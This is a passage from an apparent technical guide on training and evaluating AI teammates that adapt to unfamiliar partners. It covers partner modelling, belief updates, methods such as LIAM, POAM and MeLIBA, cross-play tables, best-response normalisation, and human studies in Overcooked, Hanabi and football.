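Suppose passive partners stay back in 80% of spells and attacking partners in 20%, independently each time. Seeing the partner stay back once multiplies the odds that it is passive by 4. If both types were equally likely at first, q rises from 50% to 80%, which is enough to make attacking the better choice. If the partner goes forward instead, q falls to 20% and the learner should keep covering.

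One sighting will mislead the learner a fifth of the time, so further sightings help:

| Sightings before choosing | Expected return per spell |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.428 |
| Partner known | 0.450 |

The mix of partners in the pool affects how quickly the learner should react. If only a fifth of the partners are passive, seeing one stay back once raises q to just 50%, and the learner needs a second sighting before it attacks. Partners with less distinct habits also take longer to recognise. If passive partners stay back 60% of the time and attacking ones 40%, each sighting changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Starting from even odds, the learner should attack only once its partner has stayed back three more times than it has gone forward.

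Because the objective counts the whole match, an agent may also benefit from giving up some reward to gain information. Suppose the learner can find out how its partner moves only by playing one test pass, which lowers its reward by 0.1. Seeing the partner move once raises the learner's reward by 0.034 per spell, so the test increases total reward if at least three spells remain.

### Choosing from a library

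One way to build an adaptive agent is to store several finished policies and switch between them. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) does this for a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own:

1. Build a population of agents with different habits, and play 300 games between each pair.
2. Choose the agent with the best average score across all pairings as the generalist policy.
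3. For each region of possible behaviour, choose the agent that scores best with a partner from that region as the specialised policy.
4. During a game, estimate the partner's habits from its play. Use the generalist policy while the estimate is uncertain, and switch to a specialised one when it is clear enough.

In the attack-or-cover example, covering is the generalist policy, and the agent switches to attacking once q passes 71%. The library makes the agent's behaviour easy to inspect, but the agent can only use responses already in the library. The stored policies may also miss opportunities such as the test pass, because they come from agents that were not choosing actions to identify a partner.

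### Policies with a memory

A recurrent policy can learn to do the inference itself. It carries a memory m from one step to the next:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the current observation, and f is a neural network that learns what to keep in the memory mₜ. The policy chooses its action from mₜ. The designer doesn't reward the policy for understanding its partner, but ordinary training with PPO can teach it to keep track of the partner if doing so raises the return.

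Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for this kind of memory in Overcooked. They divided the work into preparing ingredients and serving soup, and gave each partner a separate speed for each job. At every step, the learner could also order its partner to do one job or the other, so it benefited from finding out which job its partner did faster.

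In five kitchens, a recurrent agent trained with varied partners did better than both an agent without memory and a recurrent agent trained with only one partner. It also tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster. Most of the test partners had new combinations of speeds, so the agent couldn't simply have memorised them.

The researchers then trained simple models, called linear probes, to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game the probes did no better than chance, but their accuracy rose as the agents played. They were much less accurate for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't give orders. Its memory contained even less information about partners than the memory of the agent trained with only one partner.

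This fits the attack-or-cover calculation, where information about a partner has value only if it can change what the learner does. But "only when it matters" is slightly too strong, because the probes also became more accurate during play for the agent that couldn't give orders. The power to give orders is also unusual. A player in STS2 can influence a teammate only through passes and positioning, so its memory might contain less about the teammate.

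Mon-Williams and colleagues also ran a 600-step game in which they replaced the agent's partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens tested, as the agent gave the new partner the other job. The agent had practised for this, since half of its training games included a change of partner.

In a third experiment, the agent could not see its partner and observed only its own position and what it was holding. The partners varied in how often they made random moves. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners produced 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for the one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the agent without memory. An agent can apparently learn something about a partner just from how the work progresses.

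An agent with memory won't necessarily learn to use it this way. In the attack-or-cover example, covering is the best choice early in training, when the agent can't yet tell its partners apart. If it covers every time, it gains no experience of attacking beside passive partners, so it has no reason to learn to recognise them.

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *PADiff* that maximising a single expected return makes policies collapse into one dominant behaviour. Training can get stuck in one behaviour, though the objective doesn't require it, since the best policy in the example attacks when paired with one partner and covers when paired with the other.

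PADiff learns from recorded games and uses a diffusion model, which starts with a random action and refines it over several steps. The model can represent several good choices in the same situation, such as shooting or passing to either of two teammates. Chan and colleagues report an average improvement of 35% over earlier methods in three cooperative games. PADiff also learns to predict teammates' goals, so the improvement doesn't come from the diffusion model alone.

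### Learning to predict teammates

LIAM and POAM give the agent a separate task that encourages it to learn about its teammates. Both methods work as follows:

1. A recurrent network, the encoder, turns the learner's own observations and actions so far into a short list of numbers called an embedding.
2. Two further networks, the decoders, use the embedding to predict what each teammate currently observes and which action it will take.
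3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to reduce the prediction error:

   loss = squared error in the predicted observations − log(probability given to the teammates' actual actions).

4. The policy receives the embedding together with the current observation, and learns from the game's reward.

The second part of the loss is 0.22 if the decoder gives a probability of 0.8 to the action a teammate takes, and 1.61 if it gives a probability of 0.2. The encoder can therefore reduce the loss by recording whether a teammate usually stays back or goes forward. Training requires the teammates' observations and actions, but in a match the agent needs only its own.

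LIAM trains one agent this way. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) introduces POAM, which trains several learners that may share a team with unfamiliar players. With only one learner, POAM is equivalent to LIAM.

A small game shows why a designer shouldn't copy one adaptive agent into every free position. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each unfamiliar player chooses 1 a third of the time. With two of them as teammates, a single learner wins 4/9 of the time whichever number it chooses, so training doesn't favor either choice. If two copies of a learner join one unfamiliar player and choose independently with the same probabilities, they still win at most 4/9 of the time. Two learners that train together can instead learn different roles, with one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1. They then win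 whenever the unfamiliar player chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested POAM in a predator-prey game and four StarCraft battles, with teammates from five training algorithms. POAM earned higher final returns than the alternatives in three of the five tasks. In the other two, an otherwise similar method without the partner model eventually did about as well. Both methods did worse with teammates from new training runs than with familiar ones, but POAM still clearly outperformed the other method in the same three tasks.

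The researchers also found that, later in training, the partner model's predictions became more accurate over the course of each predator-prey game, as expected if the agent is learning about its current teammates.

### Meta-learned beliefs

An embedding may contain the agent's best guess about its partner but not how certain that guess is. In the attack-or-cover example, the learner should cover when q is 60% and attack when it is 80%, even though "passive" is the best guess in both cases.

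MeLIBA gives the policy a belief about its teammates, which the agent updates in line with Bayes' rule. A designer could program this update by hand if there were only two types of partner with known habits, but a pool of trained neural networks comes with no list of types or habits. MeLIBA therefore uses meta-learning, in which the agent practices with many partners and learns to draw conclusions about a new one from the history of play.

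### When a partner model helps

*JaxAHT* compared PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA in five tasks, including foraging tasks, in which agents collect food together on a grid, and Mini Hanabi, a reduced version of the card game. All three agents had a memory, so the comparison measures what an explicit partner model adds to an ordinary recurrent policy.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Foraging, small and large grids | All three about equal |
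| Overcooked, Cramped Room | MeLIBA best, then LIAM, then PPO |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | MeLIBA clearly ahead of LIAM and PPO |
| Mini Hanabi | PPO clearly ahead of LIAM and MeLIBA |

The researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and task. They chose the best combination using partners that appeared in neither the training nor the final test, then trained with five random seeds. This makes it less likely that one method won because its designers had tuned it more carefully. However, they tuned these three methods only with a fictitious co-play pool, so the chosen settings may be less suited to the more varied CoMeDi pool, which they also used for training.

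The paper attributes the pattern to roles. In Overcooked, the best response depends heavily on the partner, because the learner should often do the job its partner isn't doing, such as carrying onions while the partner serves soup. In the other games, a recurrent policy may already learn all it needs. The extra prediction task could then interfere with learning from the reward, because an embedding that predicts a teammate's movements well may contain little that helps the learner choose its own actions.

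The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. The paper is also inconsistent about the pools. Its main text reports that MeLIBA led in Overcooked with both pools, while a figure caption links the advantage of partner models to the more varied pool.

The Overcooked result does not necessarily contradict the finding by Mon-Williams and colleagues that plain recurrent agents learn about their partners there without help. Their probes showed that the memory contained useful information, but did not show that an explicit model would have nothing to add. Their partners also differed in speed and took orders, whereas some of the *JaxAHT* partners specialised in particular jobs.

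The benchmark also compared ways of creating training partners. No method was best in every task, but ROTATE, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi did best overall, and each led in at least one. Changing only the settings made scores in Cramped Room vary widely. Fictitious co-play did surprisingly well for an older method, and the researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for the amount of computation.

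These results are a reason to try a partner model for an STS2 teammate, because attacking and defending are roles. A recurrent PPO agent should still be the baseline, since the partner model made the agent worse in Mini Hanabi.

### Learning over several games

One match may be too short for an agent to learn how its partner plays. Meta-reinforcement learning can treat a series of matches with the same partner as a single training task, so the agent benefits from using early matches to prepare for later ones. In the attack-or-cover example, an agent that had seen its partner stay back twice in the first match would start the second with q at 94% instead of 50%.

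The agent can also update its network weights between games. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces Meta-MAPG, a training method that accounts for how these updates will change the agent's own policy and how the other players will learn in response. Versions that left out either effect did worse. The calculation becomes much harder with more players, because the number of possible joint states grows exponentially.

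#### Learning from examples in memory

In-context reinforcement learning leaves the weights unchanged. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, receives a long record of earlier play and predicts the next action. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two ways of training such a model:

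- **Algorithm Distillation** uses records of other agents learning to play with a partner, from their first random games to expert play. The hope is that a model trained to continue these records will also continue the improvement.
- **Decision-Pretrained Transformer** trains the model to predict an expert's action from a record of play with the same partner. The model has to recognise the partner and respond as the expert would.

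Both methods had worked well for single agents. Jing and colleagues tried them in OvercookedV2, where each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong deliveries lose points. Each partner kept the same policy throughout. The models trained with partners produced by reinforcement learning and were then tested with hand-written ones. A separate test used new kitchens.

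Both methods often scored below simple random baselines and showed no clear improvement over many games. Changing the length of the record and adding the partner's actions to it didn't close the gap. The penalty for wrong deliveries may help explain the very low scores, since an agent that rarely delivers also rarely loses points.

This is strong evidence against assuming that success with single agents will carry over to teamwork. It applies less to the recurrent policies described above, because they learned by playing with partners and maximising the reward, while the two transformer methods learned to imitate recorded actions.

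#### Learned learning rules

Researchers can also use meta-learning to discover the rule by which an agent updates its weights. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103, a rule that other researchers had discovered in single-player games, to train agents alongside partners that were also learning.

They separated the learner's progress from its partner's by pairing old and new versions of each. Let J₀₀ be the score of the untrained pair, J₁₁ that of the trained pair, and J₁₀ that of the trained learner with the untrained partner. In short runs of a navigation task, J₁₁ − J₀₀ was 1.066, so the pair had improved. But J₁₀ − J₀₀ was −0.119, so the learner had become slightly worse with its original partner. The pair's improvement therefore came from the partner and from how the two had adjusted to each other, which the team's score alone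 would not have shown.

In Cramped Room, agents trained with MAPPO, a team version of PPO, scored 18.49 with their own partners but 2.99 on average with ten unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with the unfamiliar partners. They also had a lower rate of collisions and blockages, 13% compared with 28% for MAPPO.

The learned rule produced agents with less rigid habits. But all the policies were fixed during these tests, so the result doesn't show that the agents adapted to each new partner.

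### What counts as a good fit

An adaptive agent works out how its partner plays, but the reward function still determines how it should respond. In the earlier shoot-or-pass example, individual reward made shooting the best choice with every partner, so an agent with that reward would gain nothing from recognising a good finisher.

Shaping bonuses can also affect an adaptive agent in a way that tests with known partners don't reveal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 per shot in the attack-or-cover example, and the learner takes 0.6 shots per spell when attacking and 0.1 when covering.

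| Learner's information | Attack, with bonus | Cover, with bonus | Best choice without bonus | Best choice with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is passive | 0.66 | 0.19 | Attack | Attack |
| Partner is attacking | 0.30 | 0.59 | Cover | Cover |
| Equal odds of either | 0.48 | 0.39 | Cover | Attack |

The bonus doesn't change the best response to either known partner, but it lowers the value of q above which the agent attacks from 71% to 38%. An agent that has just met its partner now attacks instead of covering, and its expected return under the original reward falls from 0.34 to 0.18. After one sighting, q is either 80% or 20%, so the agent makes the same choice with or without the bonus. The harm would be greatest in short matches and with partners who are hard to identify.

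Potential-based shaping avoids this problem and leaves the threshold at 71%.

Even with a sound reward, the agent doesn't learn what a partner wants from learning how that partner plays. A person who likes to attack may prefer that the agent attack too, even when defending would earn the team more reward. The designer could include that preference in the reward or let the player choose the agent's style directly.

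### Policies that take instructions

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, trained a single policy that can play in many styles. The researchers, at Tencent, used five-a-side matches in Google Research Football:

1. Before each match, draw a set of style parameters. These set how much the reward favours ten kinds of behaviour, including passing, shooting, keeping the ball and staying in formation.
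2. Calculate the rewards for that match using these parameters, and give them to every player on the team.
3. Feed the parameters into the policy along with the state of the game, so that it can learn which behaviour goes with which rewards.

Many combinations of parameters lead to unclear styles, so the researchers more often sampled values for which the policy had already concentrated its choices on fewer actions. The policy reached an Elo rating of 1,142 this way, compared with 1,029 when every value was equally likely to be sampled. That gap predicts a win rate of about 66%.

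Sun and colleagues varied four of the parameters one at a time, playing 1,000 matches at each of 20 values. The corresponding match statistics changed smoothly and almost in proportion to the parameter.

A separate language model translates written instructions into parameters. Instructions to play "tiki-taka", a short-passing style, produced the most passes and possession. Instructions to "park the bus", or defend in numbers, produced compact teams and many draws. In the full test, this translator matched the requested styles better than most of the general-purpose language models tested, but its team won less often.

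These parameters specify what the agent should value but don't describe its partner, so the same settings can have different effects with different partners. In the attack-or-cover example, a possession weight above 3 made the learner defend when paired with the passive partner but changed nothing when paired with the attacking one. Sun and colleagues measured the smooth changes in teams where the same policy controlled all four outfield players, and the effects of the controls could be less predictable with a person on the team.

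A policy could take style parameters and also keep a memory of its partner. The player would then choose the style of teammate they wanted, and the agent would adapt that style to the player.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Opponents can shape an agent's style as much as partners do. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes trying to use bonuses to teach agents to pass. The agents passed more, but mostly when they didn't need to, and they often lost the ball as a result. Penalties for losing the ball then discouraged passing. Training against a team that pressed hard worked better, and the agents learned to pass with rewards only for goals scored and conceded.

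Opponents can also mislead an agent about its partner. In the belief calculation, an attacking partner stayed back 20% of the time. Suppose that against opponents who press hard, it stays back 60% of the time, while the passive partner still does so 80%. Seeing the partner stay back once should then raise q only to 57%, and if the returns are unchanged, the learner should keep covering. An agent that had trained against ordinary opponents would put q at 80% and attack.

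The objective should therefore average over combinations of partners and opponents, and the history has to help the agent recognise both. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called MRDG. It stores earlier behaviour by teammates and opponents, then retrieves examples in which teammates earned high rewards and opponents low ones. A second network uses these examples to adjust the weights of the agent's policy. MRDG did better than earlier methods in StarCraft, Overcooked and Melting Pot, a collection of games that mix cooperation and competition.

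None of these experiments placed one adaptive agent in a team sport with both unfamiliar teammates and unfamiliar opponents. The POAM tests varied the teammates, but the prey had a fixed policy and the game's script controlled the StarCraft enemies. The Tencent football tests varied the opponents' styles, but all the learner's outfield teammates used the same policy as the learner. The MRDG tests varied both teammates and opponents, but not in a sport.

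A designer who wants an adaptive football teammate would have to run this experiment. For each training game, the designer should choose partners and opponents independently. If passive partners always appeared with pressing opponents, for example, the agent could learn to recognise the opponents and ignore its partner.

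## Testing with partners the agent has never met

To estimate how well an agent will play with strangers, the designer stops all learning, pairs the agent with partners it has never met, and compares each result with what a well-suited teammate would have achieved in its place. Unlike the partner-swap test, which trains a new learner beside each partner, this test measures one finished policy.

### Choosing the test partners

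The partners used for testing should play no part in training the agent or choosing its settings. They should also play differently from the training partners, and agents trained by the same method with new random seeds often don't. Wang and colleagues, who built the ZSC-Eval toolkit, found that self-play agents from new seeds closely resembled those already in the training pools.

They also ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents did with people in two Overcooked kitchens, and checked which artificial partners gave the same ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order.

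| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so small differences in correlation mean little. The correlation of 0.10 reflects a much larger disagreement. In Counter Circuit, the COLE method came fourth with people but first with self-play partners. *JaxAHT* also found that COLE did best with self-play teammates, although it was often the weakest method overall. COLE's training partners were probably similar to these self-play teammates.

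Each ZSC-Eval partner gets bonuses or penalties for up to three kinds of event, such as a 5-point penalty for every pass in football. It also keeps the game's own reward, which gives it a reason to cooperate. The toolkit drops any Overcooked partner that can't deliver a soup even with an agent trained to suit it. It then selects up to 30 partners that call for different responses, and adds earlier, less skilled versions of them.

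Many of Hidden-Utility Self-Play's training partners are made in nearly the same way as the test partners, so this test may favour it. It came first in 48% of the toolkit's Overcooked comparisons, more than any other method. When paired with people, it came first in Counter Circuit but third in Coordination Ring.

Testing with several kinds of partner makes it less likely that one method benefits from a resemblance like this. The *JaxAHT* collection combines hand-written scripts, policies from four training methods, and models based on human play. Sheng and Paleja added language models told to play as agreeable, extraverted or neurotic people.

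The test game also has to make cooperation matter. In the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, Wang and colleagues found little difference between training methods, and even self-play did well. Adding more recipes to the kitchens made the differences much clearer.

An agent can also fail because the surroundings are new. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with familiar and new partners in familiar and new layouts, in a small task where two agents must meet at the same goal. Agents from ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved, even with familiar partners. Self-play agents trained on many layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When the layout and partner were both new, these agents earned about half as much as agents trained with varied layouts and partners. In football, the designer could vary the starting positions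 and opponents separately from the partners.

### Building a cross-play table

A cross-play table has a row for each trained agent and a column for each partner:

1. Train the agent from several random seeds, and give each resulting policy its own row.
2. Add a column for each unseen partner. For comparison, add columns for the training partner and for agents trained by the same method from other seeds.
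3. Add a row for the best response to each partner.
4. Play the same number of matches for every pair, with the agent in each position. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots, so an agent could be good in one position and useless in the other.
5. Record the sparse reward for each pair, and count the events for both players.

The table should use the sparse reward because an agent can collect shaping bonuses without helping the team. Shaped returns also aren't comparable between agents trained with different shaping weights, because the weights change what the return measures.

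The number of partners limits how much a designer can conclude, however many matches each pair plays. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 12 partners they had never met. The partners had different preferences and were often out of the agents' sight. In one layout, the researchers' agent clearly did better, averaging 249.0 points (standard error 12.2) against 165.5 (standard error 10.6) for the best alternative. In another, the averages were 25.4 (standard error 8.9) and 24.0 (standard error 4.3), so either agent could be better.

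### Normalising by the best response

A low score can mean that the agent played badly or that its partner was weak. To separate the two, ZSC-Eval and JaxAHT divide the agent's return by the return of the best response to the same partner:

normalised score = agent's return / best response's return.

Suppose the designer tests policies X and Y with a weak partner and a strong one:

| | Weak partner | Strong partner | Mean |
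|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 50 | 200 | 125 |
| Policy X | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Policy Y | 20 | 150 | 85 |
| X, normalised | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Y, normalised | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 |

Y has the higher raw mean, but X has the higher normalised mean. Normalising makes each point earned with the weak partner count four times as much as a point earned with the strong one. The raw mean is the better measure if the designer wants as many points as possible across all matches, and the normalised mean is better if a novice's match should matter as much as an expert's.

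The ratio works only if the best response earns a clearly positive return. Goal difference can be zero or negative, so for full matches the designer could report how many goals the agent falls short of the best response. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their football test by counting only goals scored in an attacking drill against one defender and a goalkeeper. Self-play agents had a normalised score of 0.20, and the other six methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

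The choice of average can also hide an agent's failures with some partners. ZSC-Eval uses the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 with 15 partners and 0 with the other five. Its ordinary mean is 0.675, but its interquartile mean is 0.9 because all five failures are excluded. Since each of those five partners could represent a group of players, the designer should also report the worst results.

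### When the best response is underestimated

Nobody knows the true best response to a partner in a complicated game, so researchers train an agent to approximate it. For most partners, *JaxAHT* trained a PPO agent from scratch with that partner alone. It then paired each of these agents with every partner and used the highest return with each partner as the reference. Still, some of the agents it was evaluating beat these references with partners they had never met.

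The paper's explanation is that training with many partners teaches skills that carry over to a new partner, while learning from scratch with a single partner may be hard. A reference that is too low inflates the normalised score, which can then exceed 1. The inflation is probably greatest for the partners who are hardest to learn with, so it can change which policy looks best.

In the example above, suppose the "weak" partner was just hard to learn to play with, and a better-trained agent could earn 160 points with it instead of 50. X's normalised mean falls to (0.25 + 0.60)/2 = 0.425 and Y's falls to (0.125 + 0.75)/2 = 0.4375, so Y is now ahead, although neither policy has changed. The order reverses once the true best response to that partner earns more than about 133 points.

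*JaxAHT* raised each reference to the highest return that any tested agent had achieved. This keeps scores from exceeding 1, but the references may still be too low if every agent did badly. A better agent tested later would also lower the other agents' scores. Designers should therefore publish the raw returns and the references, so that others can recalculate the scores.

When a partner follows a simple script, the designer may be able to write its ideal teammate by hand, as JaxAHT does for some of its foraging scripts. For other partners, JaxAHT suggests starting that teammate's training from an agent that already cooperates well.

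### Telling the failures apart

A low score can come from a reward that taught the wrong role, a policy that depends on one partner's habits, or a partner nobody could help. In this invented kitchen, learners A and B both trained with a partner who carries onions to the pots. The table shows how many soups the team serves per game.

| | Onion carrier (training partner) | Onion carrier, opposite route | Server | Blocker |
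|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Learner A | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Learner B | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

#### The wrong role

Learner A does badly even with the partner it trained with, so a partner's unfamiliar habits can't be the cause. It does well with the server, who needs someone to bring onions. With its training partner, A puts 15 onions in pots but picks up only three dishes, so both cooks do the same job and finished soups sit in the pots. The best response to this partner is to leave the onions to it and pick up ten dishes.

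The designer can check whether the reward caused this by using the event counts to calculate each policy's score under A's reward function. Suppose that function gives 20 points for each soup the team serves and 8 for each onion the learner puts in a pot. Ignoring discounting, A scores 5 × 20 + 15 × 8 = 220, while the best response scores 10 × 20 = 200. The reward favours the wrong role, so the designer should change it.

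If the onion bonus is 3 instead of 8, A earns 145 and the best response still earns 200. The reward now favours serving, but training failed to find the better policy. Changing the reward might still help A learn, but more exploration or a different algorithm could solve the problem without that change.

#### One partner's habits

Learner B plays perfectly with its training partner, but its score drops sharply with another partner who does the same job by a different route. Suppose it picks up 10 dishes per game with the first partner and 3 with the second, while collisions rise from 5 to 60. B has learned a suitable role but depends on its partner taking a particular route. When paired with the server, B still waits by the pots with a dish, so nobody brings enough onions. B needs more varied training partners, and a new shaping weight probably wouldn't help.

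Training with a single partner doesn't always limit an agent to playing well with that partner. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play the card game Hanabi with different scripted partners. Most of the agents learned to play well only with partners they had trained with, but training with one partner led to a much more general policy.

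An adaptive policy may also score low at first because it has not yet adapted to its partner's behavior. The designer can check by counting events separately for the first and second halves of each match. If the agent is adapting, it should begin to do the missing job and collide less often in the second half.

#### A partner nobody could help

The blocker stands in front of the only dish dispenser all game, so every agent paired with it scores zero, including the best response. The event counts show full pots and no dishes picked up. The blocker's column can't be used to compare learners, so the designer should leave it out of the average and report it separately.

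When the best response to a partner scores zero, the cause could still be failed training. One of the *JaxAHT* foraging scripts waits until its teammate is standing next to the food before approaching it. An agent that never goes first could learn nothing from this partner, making the partner look hopeless even though a teammate that did go first could work with it. Before discarding a partner, the designer should therefore try it with a hand-written teammate and with every other agent in the table.

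### When people's ratings and scores differ

People may dislike a teammate that helps them score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people to play Hanabi, a game where players can't see their own cards. Each person played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, a learned agent designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers didn't tell them which was which.

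Players' scores with Other-Play and SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but players favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding and skill. One player earned 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating.

Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is harder with an unpredictable partner. Some players reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up on working with it, so a low workload isn't always a good sign.

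The larger study *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's cross-play score, its average score with unrelated AI partners, had no significant correlation with its ratings (r = 0.05), and the two agents with the highest cross-play scores received low ratings.

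Learned agents weren't always unpopular. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that discourages private conventions.

Ratings and scores agreed better in Overcooked. In the ZSC-Eval study of 145 participants, Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of the agents generally matched the scores. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the 0.20 in Hanabi comes from individual ratings, while Wang and colleagues compared averages over many people, which removes much of the variation between them. The Overcooked comparison also included a self-play agent that was clearly worse than the rest.

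The Honor of Kings and Hidden-Utility Self-Play studies also found that people can prefer an agent even when it doesn't improve the team's results.

### What people value in a teammate

Visible mistakes seem to be damaging. In the 2025 Hanabi study, people could press a button whenever their partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card it should have identified as unplayable.

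Siu and colleagues also estimated that an agent's teamwork rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it discarded a card known to be playable in one more of every hundred moves. This is an extrapolation, because only the random agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves. These measures also have only one value per agent, so the estimate rests on seven agents despite the large number of people.

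Someone designing a football agent could count similar mistakes in the cross-play matches, such as passing to an empty part of the pitch when a teammate is free. A move that only looks bad could have the same effect as a real mistake. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to people in advance.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained a single Overcooked policy whose reward had adjustable weights for delivering soup, putting onions in pots and putting soup in dishes. Players could set each behaviour to "discourage", "neutral" or "encourage". Players found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they had this control.

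### Recent tests with people

In some recent studies, the agent with the best scores also received the best ratings. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agent trained with varied partners and layouts earned the most points, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in both. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports data from 119 people. An adaptive agent earned higher team scores than two alternatives. People also trusted it more than an agent trained as a best response, and felt that they worked together more smoothly.

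Good results didn't always satisfy people. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that people won 13 of 21 games with an AI teammate but rated the team's cohesion at 2.4 out of 6 on average. Winners gave higher ratings than the others (2.82 versus 1.94), but theirs were still low. When Sheng and Paleja put two people and an agent in the same game kitchen, people trusted the agent less than their human teammate. Their game waited for everyone to choose an action before moving on, so it didn't test whether people could keep up with the agent in real time.

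Ratings of a human teammate are a useful reference for ratings of an agent, much as the best response's score is for an agent's score. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) made this comparison while developing questionnaires about cooperation. In one of its studies, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

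To compare agents, Kang and colleagues hid which agent people were playing with and balanced the order of the agents across participants. After each game, people rated their coordination with the agent from 1 to 7, while the software recorded every move and collision. A designer can then check whether low ratings go with collisions, idle time or a particular kind of mistake.

To test a football teammate, the designer should recruit both novices and experts, since the two groups judged the same Hanabi agent differently. The test should include free play as well as matches played for points, as the Hidden-Utility Self-Play study did. Siu and colleagues point out that the Electronic Arts case study on complementary teammates didn't measure what human players thought of the agent.
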